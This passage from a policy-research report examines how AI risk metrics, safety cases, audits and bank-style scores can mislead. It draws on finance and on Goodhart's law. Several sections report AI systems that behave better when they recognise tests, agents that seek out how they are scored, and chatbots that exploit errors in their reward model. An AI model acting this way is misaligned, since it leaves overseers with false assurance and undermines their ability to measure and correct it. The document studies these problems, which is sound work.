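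Tests might support the 15% and 30% figures, but only if success in a laboratory predicts success against a real company. For the other figures, modellers usually have to ask experts. Touzet and colleagues recommend structured interviews that also check each expert's accuracy on questions with known answers, and they want modellers to report a range instead of a single number.

They also warn that modellers often overlook connections between the steps. Suppose half of the criminal groups are skilled, with an 18% chance of getting in and a 35% chance of then reaching the control systems. For the other half, the chances are 2% and 5%. The averages are 10% and 20%, and multiplying them gives a 2% chance of passing both steps. But nearly all the groups that get in are skilled, so the true chance is 3.2%. The simple calculation therefore understates the risk by more than a third, even though both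 averages are correct.

Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines. All five fields combine probability estimates with fixed requirements that rule out certain failures. AI developers cannot yet offer many such guarantees, because a model's behaviour emerges from training rather than from a design that an engineer can check part by part.

In one arrangement that Touzet and colleagues suggest, regulators would require developers to build risk models, independent experts would audit the models, and regulators would compare the results with limits on how much risk society will accept. This would make AI risk estimates mandated risk metrics in the full sense. Touzet and colleagues cite Jorion's textbook on VaR as part of their evidence that modelling has reduced risk in finance, but the record of mandatory models there is more mixed.

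*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) goes further and proposes that AI systems should need minimum scores to operate. Each system would receive five scores from 0 to 100, on matters such as risk and human control, and regulators would refuse permission if any score fell below its minimum. Good record-keeping could then not make up for weak controls, whereas in Canada's questionnaire points for safeguards can lower the risk score. Saparning's scheme still depends on having tests that justify each score.

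### Estimating risk while a system runs

A risk model that a developer completes before release soon goes out of date as users and software change. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a statistical system that would keep updating the estimate. They define risk as expected harm, which means multiplying the harm from each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results:

*R* = Σ *L*(*ω*) × *p*(*ω*)

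Here *ω* is an outcome, *L* is the harm it causes and *p* is its probability. They then divide the total into the parts that come from the system's data, hardware and model, and give each part a budget.

In each cycle, CENTRY predicts how the AI system will interact with its surroundings, compares the prediction with what happens, and infers which of the three parts might explain any mismatch. It then updates its estimates and can restrict the part that seems responsible. Banerjee and Raju prove that the total risk stays within budget under certain assumptions, and illustrate the method with an example.

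The difficulty is the link between surprises and harm. Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that CENTRY does not directly measure the harm, its probability or the total risk. It infers them from behaviour, using ratings that somebody has to calibrate. That could work for frequent, minor failures, because the operator can compare the ratings with actual losses. A disaster that happens once in ten years provides no such data, and the system may behave as predicted until it occurs.

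Very different dangers can also have the same expected harm. A 1% chance of losing $1bn and a one-in-10,000 chance of losing $100bn both have an expected loss of $10m. A developer with a fixed limit on expected harm could therefore accept the risk of ever larger disasters as long as they were unlikely enough, much as a trader can under a limit on expected shortfall.

The three-way division is also a simplification, and Banerjee and Raju do not claim that anyone can tell from behaviour alone which part is responsible. Their basic version has no separate budgets for human oversight or for interactions with other AI systems, although an operator could add them. Without them, an operator who stayed within budget by relying on less careful human checks could be moving risk to where the figures do not clearly show it.

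### Putting a probability on a safety case

Readers of a safety case still have to decide how much to believe its top claim. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to express this belief as a probability. Their example was an argument that a model lacks the ability to cause serious harm through cyberattacks. Its top claim was that releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. This rested on two other claims, that the model would not make conventional attackers more effective and that it could not create new kinds of attack.

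The probability on the top claim is easy to misread. Barrett and colleagues compare it to a weather forecast. If forecasts of a sunny day have been right 19 times out of 20, a listener can have 95% confidence in the next one. The 95% describes the reliability of the forecast, not the amount of sunshine. Similarly, 95% confidence in a safety case means a 5% chance that the argument fails to support its claim. If it does fail, the risk could be large or small, so the 5% is not the chance of catastrophe. Forecasters can check their record over thousands of days, but nobody has a comparable record for AI safety cases.

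Barrett and colleagues used a method called Assurance 2.0, which Bloomfield and Rushby developed around the search for defeaters. An assessor gives each piece of the argument a probability and combines them in one of two ways. The product method multiplies the probabilities, assuming that the pieces fail independently. The sum-of-doubts method adds up the chances that each piece is wrong and subtracts the total from 100%, which gives a cautious figure even if the pieces tend to fail together. For a fragment with seven pieces, all of them necessary, the results are:

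| Confidence in each piece | Overall, by product | Overall, by sum of doubts |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 48% | 30% |
| 95% | 70% | 65% |
| 99% | 93% | 93% |
| 99.3% | 95% | 95% |

Barrett and colleagues needed 99.3% confidence in each of seven pieces of a safety case to reach 95% confidence overall. They doubt that developers can reach 99.3% when a piece concerns uncertain future events. A complete safety case has many more than seven pieces, and with 20, each would need about 99.7%.

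A safety case can be more reliable if two separate arguments support the same claim. If each argument is 90% reliable and they have no weakness in common, the chance that both fail is 1%. Two arguments that rely on the same tests would share any fault in those tests.

Before anyone does the arithmetic, somebody must judge what counts as an "unacceptable" risk, how to divide the argument, and when the search for defeaters has gone on long enough. The confidence level also depends on the wording of the top claim. Barrett and colleagues point out that a developer can make a strong claim with less confidence or a weaker claim with more. "The model poses no cyber risk" might warrant 60% confidence, while "the chance of more than $10bn in damage is below 1%" might warrant 95%. If a rule demanded 95%, a developer could comply by weakening the claim, and a director who saw only the percentage would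 not know the claim had changed.

The probabilities for the individual pieces also come from opinion. In the Delphi method, experts give estimates, consider each other's reasons and then revise their estimates. Barrett and colleagues tried a version with language models in place of the experts, so that outsiders could more easily reproduce the estimates and read the reasoning. However, models trained on much the same text may all make the same mistake.

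Barrett and colleagues conclude that credible figures are hard to obtain, but that trying to obtain them improves the safety case because it shows developers which doubts matter most. They want people outside the company to look for flaws. Touzet and colleagues, whose paper shares two authors with Barrett's, add that a safety case cannot replace a risk model because it is not designed to estimate how likely or severe each harm is. They would use the risk model as part of the safety case's evidence.

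### What one test score leaves out

Both risk models and safety cases depend on test results, which can change a great deal with the scoring method. Suppose a model has an independent 95% chance of answering each question correctly on any one try. It will score about 95% if the tester asks each question once, but about 77% if the tester asks each question five times and counts only those the model answers correctly every time.

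If the model instead always failed the same 5% of questions, the two scores would be equal. Comparing the scores therefore shows whether the model's mistakes vary between attempts.

Which score matters depends on the danger. A hospital that relies on a model needs it to be right every time, so the stricter score is the better guide. An attacker needs only one success, and a model that completes a harmful task in 5% of attempts has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts. A tester who ran the task once would most likely report that the model could not do it.

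Some models also show signs of recognising when they are being tested, so their behaviour in tests may be a poor guide to their behaviour in use.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI capability has no unit like the degree Celsius, which represents the same amount anywhere on the scale. A rise from 50% to 60% on a benchmark may reflect a small advance or a large one. A company can still set a capability tier at 60% and check whether a model has reached it, but it cannot assume that a model at 50% is safely below the dangerous level, or that the next ten points will take as long as the last ten.

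### Auditors who choose their own tests

Outside auditors might catch some of these problems if they had enough access. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues propose that independent experts examine a developer's confidential records, staff and internal systems, as well as its models. This goes well beyond current law. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use third parties and disclose how much those parties were involved, but it does not require an audit.

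The proposal has four levels of assurance. At the first, which Brundage and colleagues consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. They recommend this level as a minimum for all developers of advanced models. For the leading developers, they recommend the second level as a near-term goal, with auditors having more access and relying less on the company's statements. At the fourth level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible.

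Several of the safeguards address Goodhart's law:

| Way to game an audit | Proposed safeguard |
|---|---|
| The company picks measures on which it does well | Auditors choose the measures and can widen the audit as they go |
| Somebody changes the pass mark after seeing the results | Auditors record their questions, measures and criteria beforehand |
| The company trains its model on the test questions | Auditors keep the questions private, and the company agrees not to view, store or train on them |
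| The company breaks that agreement | Auditors plant recognisable "canary" data in the test, which can later reveal that a model trained on it |
| The company submits a safer version than the one it sells | Auditors check that the two match |

Brundage and colleagues would also tie each finding to a particular version of the model and its safeguards. If either changed significantly, the finding would lapse until auditors had reviewed it. This would have helped with the Nimrod, whose safety case described insulation that had deteriorated or was missing. For AI, however, there is no agreement on how large a change must be to count as significant, and developers update their models often.

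The safeguards also partly conflict with one another. Private tests are harder to game, but outsiders cannot judge their quality. Standard measures make companies easier to compare but also give them a fixed target to aim for. Brundage and colleagues would add a body modelled on the US board that oversees company auditors, to inspect the AI auditors.

Auditors' financial incentives are a more familiar problem. An auditor who hopes for repeat business has a reason to be lenient, even if the fee for the current audit doesn't depend on the result. Brundage and colleagues want limits on how much an auditing firm earns from any one client, and research into ways to pay auditors without making them dependent on the companies they audit. Several of the proposal's authors work for organisations that already evaluate AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and that would probably get more work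 if developers adopted it.

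## Where the comparison between banks and AI developers holds and fails

Most of the evidence that firms distort risk metrics comes from finance, and it applies to AI developers only where the causes are the same. Banks had a reason to understate risk because a lower estimate reduced the capital they had to hold, and they could do so because the rules let them choose how to calculate it. The damage in finance was limited because losses eventually exposed many bad estimates, nearly all of those losses were financial, and capital absorbed some of them.

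### Rewards and discretion

Even a slightly lower estimate of default risk reduces the capital a bank must hold. Under most AI rules, a lower estimate matters only if it moves a system below a threshold, so developers are most tempted to lower the estimate when a system is just above one.

AI developers have more discretion than banks. A bank builds its own model, but a supervisor approves it and the rules fix the 8% capital requirement. Under the EU's code of practice and the laws of California and New York, developers largely choose both their tests and the level of risk they will accept. A developer can therefore comply by setting a generous threshold or describing it vaguely, without understating its risks.

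That makes underreporting less likely under current law than developers' wide discretion suggests. Underreporting would become more tempting if regulators set the thresholds and left developers to estimate the risk. Developers would then be in much the same position as the German banks that estimated lower default risk where those estimates determined their capital requirements.

### A bank-style score for AI models

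Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes a system of this kind. Macro-prudential regulation deals with risks that build up across a whole industry. The proposal covers models that AI companies use for their own research and other internal work, which are among the least regulated because most product rules apply only on release. It would start as a voluntary pilot and use three scores:

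| Score | What it is meant to capture | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Effective Compute-at-Risk | How much damage a model could do if it pursued the wrong goals | Training compute × autonomy × reach |
| Cumulative Red-Team Hours | How thoroughly experts have tried to make the model misbehave | Hours, weighted by the testers' independence and access |
| Alignment Robustness Score | How consistently the model behaves safely under pressure | Results of standard tests, from 0 to 1 |

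Worse scores would trigger stricter controls, such as isolation from networks, fewer tools, slower deployment or an independent audit. Mehta calls these buffers, although none is a reserve of money.

Autonomy and reach are each rated from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and most widely used systems in the industry. If a developer rates a model trained with 10²⁶ operations at 0.6 for autonomy and 0.3 for reach, the first score is 1.8 × 10²⁵. An outside evaluator who rated the same model at 0.8 and 0.5 would get 4 × 10²⁵, more than twice as much.

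Mehta accepts that these scores are only estimates, but points out that banks' risk-weighted assets are estimates too and have still proved useful for setting requirements. The comparison holds only in part, because supervisors can use borrowers' defaults to correct a bank's risk weights over time, but have no similar record of AI disasters to check whether a reach of 0.3 was too low.

To limit gaming, Mehta borrows several safeguards from banking. Trained evaluators would use standard tables to rate autonomy and reach, and the resulting standard score would set a floor for the developer's own score. If regulators copied the 72.5% floor that banks face, the developer in the example would have to use a score of at least 2.9 × 10²⁵. It would also disclose its own score beside the standard one, so that others could see the gap. Outside auditors would have the right to check the ratings, and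 developers would pay penalties for material misreporting.

These safeguards carry over well from banks to AI developers because they don't depend on a record of past disasters. They can show that a developer has rated itself more favourably than the standard tables would, but not that the tables are wrong.

The other scores also have weaknesses. Mehta's provisional weights count an hour of testing with full access to a model's internals five times as much as an hour through its public interface. If the testers are equally independent, 1,000 hours through the public interface therefore count as much as 200 hours with full access. A developer could still raise the total with easy, repetitive testing, so Mehta wants to discount duplicated work.

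Because the scales are also relative, companies' autonomy ratings would stay the same if all their models became twice as autonomous. Fixed risk weights don't have this problem. Mehta sees the scale's movement with the industry as an advantage, and would add separate triggers for dangerous test results. Without those triggers, the score could fail to reflect part of the industry-wide build-up it is supposed to measure.

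### Why AI has no equivalent of capital

Two Federal Reserve economists think that less of the bank framework carries over. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, study AI agents, systems that take actions such as sending payments or changing code. They would keep much of the way banks manage their models, including a register of models, independent challenge and continuous monitoring. They also adapt the banks' formula for expected credit losses:

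expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × reach

The probability of at least one harmful action grows with the number of steps an agent takes before anyone checks its work. If each step has a one-in-10,000 chance of a harmful action, that probability is about 1% over 100 steps and 9.5% over 1,000.

Nagaraj and Lee argue that a developer cannot hold anything like capital against this harm. A euro of capital offsets a euro of loss, whatever the cause. But an agent might leak customer records, lose money and break a regulation in a single session, and there is no accepted rate for converting one of these harms into another. Safeguards are not interchangeable either, because extra hours of human review cannot make a payment reversible. Some harm, such as leaked data, is also permanent, so no reserve can undo it.

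They therefore replace the single risk figure with a set of acceptable combinations of safeguards. For example, a company might let an agent make payments of up to $10,000 if a person approves each one, or up to $500 if a person checks one in ten. Either combination could keep every type of harm within its limit.

The lack of a common unit is not a decisive objection. Courts put a price on injuries, and banks already hold capital against losses from fraud and failed computer systems. Nagaraj and Lee reply that any such price hides a value judgement. But setting a separate limit for each harm also requires such judgements. They are explicit in California's law, which sets one threshold for casualties and another for damage in dollars.

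Irreversible harm is harder to fit into the bank framework. Suppose an agent has a 0.5% chance of taking an irreversible action that costs $100m, and a rule limits its 99% expected shortfall to $20m. The action accounts for half of the worst 1% of cases, so expected shortfall is at least $50m. Detecting the action afterwards does not reduce that figure. The developer has to cut the probability to at most 0.2%, for example by removing the agent's access to the system it could damage.

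This reasoning depends on human reviewers being unable to stop the action in time. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that if reviewers can stop it, review can partly replace prevention. In the example, reviewers who blocked 60% of such actions would also bring the figure down to $20m. Nagaraj and Lee describe their numbers as illustrative and have not worked out how to estimate real ones.

The two proposals are similar in some ways. Mehta's buffers restrict what a model can do, much like the safeguards that Nagaraj and Lee want. Mehta also concedes that AI has no lender of last resort, as the financial system has in a central bank that rescues it when its buffers fail. The proposals differ mainly on whether a single score should determine the restrictions. Because Mehta multiplies compute by reach, a very powerful model in a sealed environment scores close to zero. To prevent this, Mehta adds a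 minimum reach for the most capable models, which is a step towards separate limits.

Mehta also considers the objection that ratios and tiers borrowed from banking would look rigorous and so give false assurance. Mehta replies that pilot exercises would test the scores before anyone treated them as finished measurements. This works only if the exercises produce enough informative results to show when a score is wrong.

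### How many tests would expose an error?

The Basel Committee's backtest checks a one-day 99% VaR about 250 times a year. The test is noisy, but a model that is badly wrong will usually fail it within a year or two.

Now suppose an AI developer wants to show that a system fails at most once in 10,000 uses. If the true failure rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, the chance of *n* independent trials without a failure would be (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, the developer needs enough trials to bring that chance down to 5%:

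*n* = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.9999) ≈ 30,000

At 250 trials a year, this would take 120 years. If one trial failed, the developer would need about 47,000 in total.

A computer can quickly run 30,000 short tests for everyday failures, but making those tests independent is harder. If the developer writes 300 scenarios with 100 variants each, and the system always handles either all the variants of a scenario or none, passing all 30,000 tests provides only as much evidence as passing 300 independent ones. That supports a failure rate of at most about 1 in 100. Even a rate of 1 in 10,000 may be too high, since a system used a million times a day would fail 100 times daily.

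For severe harms, AI developers have no daily record of outcomes and cannot safely run full trials, such as letting a model assist thousands of real attempts to build a biological weapon and counting the successes. They can test parts of the task, but they still have to judge how success in those parts relates to the final harm. Months of harmless use are not conclusive, because a capable attacker may not have tried yet. Attackers also change their methods in response to safeguards, so past attacks are a poor guide to future ones.

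Banks face a similar problem with their rarest risks. Their credit formula relies on an estimate of the one-in-a-thousand-year loss, and a supervisor would need about 3,000 independent years without a larger loss to confirm it with 95% confidence. Whether a risk metric can be checked therefore depends more on how often the harm occurs than on whether it involves banks or AI. An employer could compare a hiring tool's predictions with thousands of outcomes, much as a bank backtests VaR, but no one can make that comparison for a catastrophe that has never happened.

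### When the system can respond to the test

An AI model may behave better when it recognises a test, a problem for which Nagaraj and Lee find no equivalent in banking. A loan does not become safer because a bank is examining it. The car industry does offer a precedent, as Volkswagen's diesel software recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. But Volkswagen's engineers designed the software to do this, whereas an AI model could develop such behaviour in training without anyone intending it.

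Suppose a model causes harm in 1% of real uses, but recognises 80% of tests and causes no harm in those. Testers will measure a failure rate of about 0.2%. Even 30,000 tests of the same kind would only make them more confident in the wrong figure.

A developer that reports 0.2% in good faith is not underreporting, because it has no information that supports a higher number. The report still falsely reassures its readers. Penalties for misreporting would not help, and an auditor who repeated the same tests would get the same result.

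AI systems may also look for information about the test itself. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents in one incident seemed to be motivated mainly by learning how they were scored. Keeping test questions secret from a company is therefore not enough if the system being tested can find out how it is scored.

### When the best scores are the largest errors

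A metric can also fail without any awareness on the system's part, because the option with the highest score tends to be one whose score is too high. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) showed in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the damage depends on how common very large errors are. In their basic model, a score is the true value plus an independent error. The error has a heavy tail if very large errors are much more common than under a normal distribution.

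As a simplified example, suppose a developer scores 100,000 versions of a model for safety, and their true safety is spread evenly from 0 to 100. The test measures safety exactly for all but one version in a thousand. For those versions, a loophole adds hundreds or thousands of points, regardless of how safe they are.

| Versions the developer selects | Average true safety |
|---|---|
| All | 50 |
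| Top half by score | 75 |
| Top 1% | 95 |
| Top 0.1% | 50 |

Stricter selection helps at first, but the top 0.1% are all versions that benefited from the loophole, and they are no safer on average than versions chosen at random. The same kind of selection made the least volatile shares in Maymin and Maymin's data look safer than they were.

If true values and errors are both normally distributed, stricter selection keeps improving the true value, though by less than the scores suggest. If a test's scores have a correlation of 0.99 with true safety, then by El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rules of thumb, the test remains informative with normal errors even when the developer selects one version in billions. But with heavy-tailed errors, selecting fewer than the top 14% could already be counterproductive. In the worst case they construct, the largest errors occur among the most harmful options, and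 the expected true value falls without limit as selection becomes stricter.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, found a similar problem in chatbot training. Developers often train a chatbot to earn a high score from a second model that predicts human approval, and penalise it for moving too far from its original behaviour. If the score has heavy-tailed errors, the chatbot can earn an extremely high score with almost no penalty and be no more useful than before. Researchers can sometimes check for this property, and when Kwa and colleagues examined two scoring models, the scores looked mostly light-tailed.

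Maier, Maier and David argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) that developers cannot know in advance when further optimisation will start to do harm, and that harm is a plausible default for general-purpose AI. The first claim is convincing because developers cannot fully measure the true goal. The second is weaker because not knowing how the errors are distributed is not evidence that their distribution has a heavy tail.

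Factors other than the error's tail also matter. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, let the error depend on the true value. In one of their examples, the true value fell faster when the error had a lighter tail. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that an imperfect measure can still improve on current results if the system's capabilities are limited enough.

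A regulator's test can be useful or misleading depending on how hard developers optimise for it. A developer that tests two versions of a model and releases the safer one runs little risk of choosing one whose score is badly wrong, but the risk is much greater if the developer keeps adjusting a model until it passes.

### How far each effect carries over

In the table below, "shown" means researchers have evidence of the effect under an AI rule. "Likely" means the effect's main causes are present but there is little or no direct evidence of it, and "speculative" means a main cause is absent or unknown.

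| Effect found in finance | Where it might recur | Transfer to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding a bad result | Hiring audits | Shown, in a few cases |
| Choosing a convenient estimate | Developers' risk estimates, if regulators set the limits | Likely |
| False assurance | Safety tests of advanced models | Likely |
| Risk displacement | Hiring software | Likely |
| Risk displacement | Advanced models | Speculative |
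| Many firms in trouble at once | Companies that rely on the same AI model | Speculative |

The evidence that companies withhold results comes from auditors, who report that clients paid for hiring audits and then did not publish them. Many managers similarly did not disclose weak accounting controls. An AI developer's convenient risk estimate would be harder to expose than a bank's, because the developer has more methods to choose from and there are fewer outcomes that could contradict the estimate.

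False assurance is likely for a similar reason, since a wrong belief about a rare danger can last for years. A reassuring result also lets a company release a profitable product, and UBS's managers relied on their risk figures when they supported what the managers wanted to do. The main reason to doubt that false assurance is likely is that judges in Kentucky often overrode the risk scores they were given. Nobody has tested how company directors or regulators respond to AI safety results.

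A rule can displace risk only if the risk has somewhere else to go. Rules on hiring software can shift risk to human recruiters, as may have happened at the employer that stopped using such tools in New York City. Developers of advanced models could keep a powerful model for internal use or stay below a compute threshold, but no study has shown that a rule caused a developer to do either.

Similar risk limits can get banks into trouble together by forcing them all to sell at once. Current AI rules do not force companies to act together. Nagaraj and Lee describe another way that failures can coincide, in which agents built on one model share its faults, so using more of them does not spread the risk. A required metric could add to this danger if every developer adjusted its models to pass the same test, because they might all then miss the same problem.
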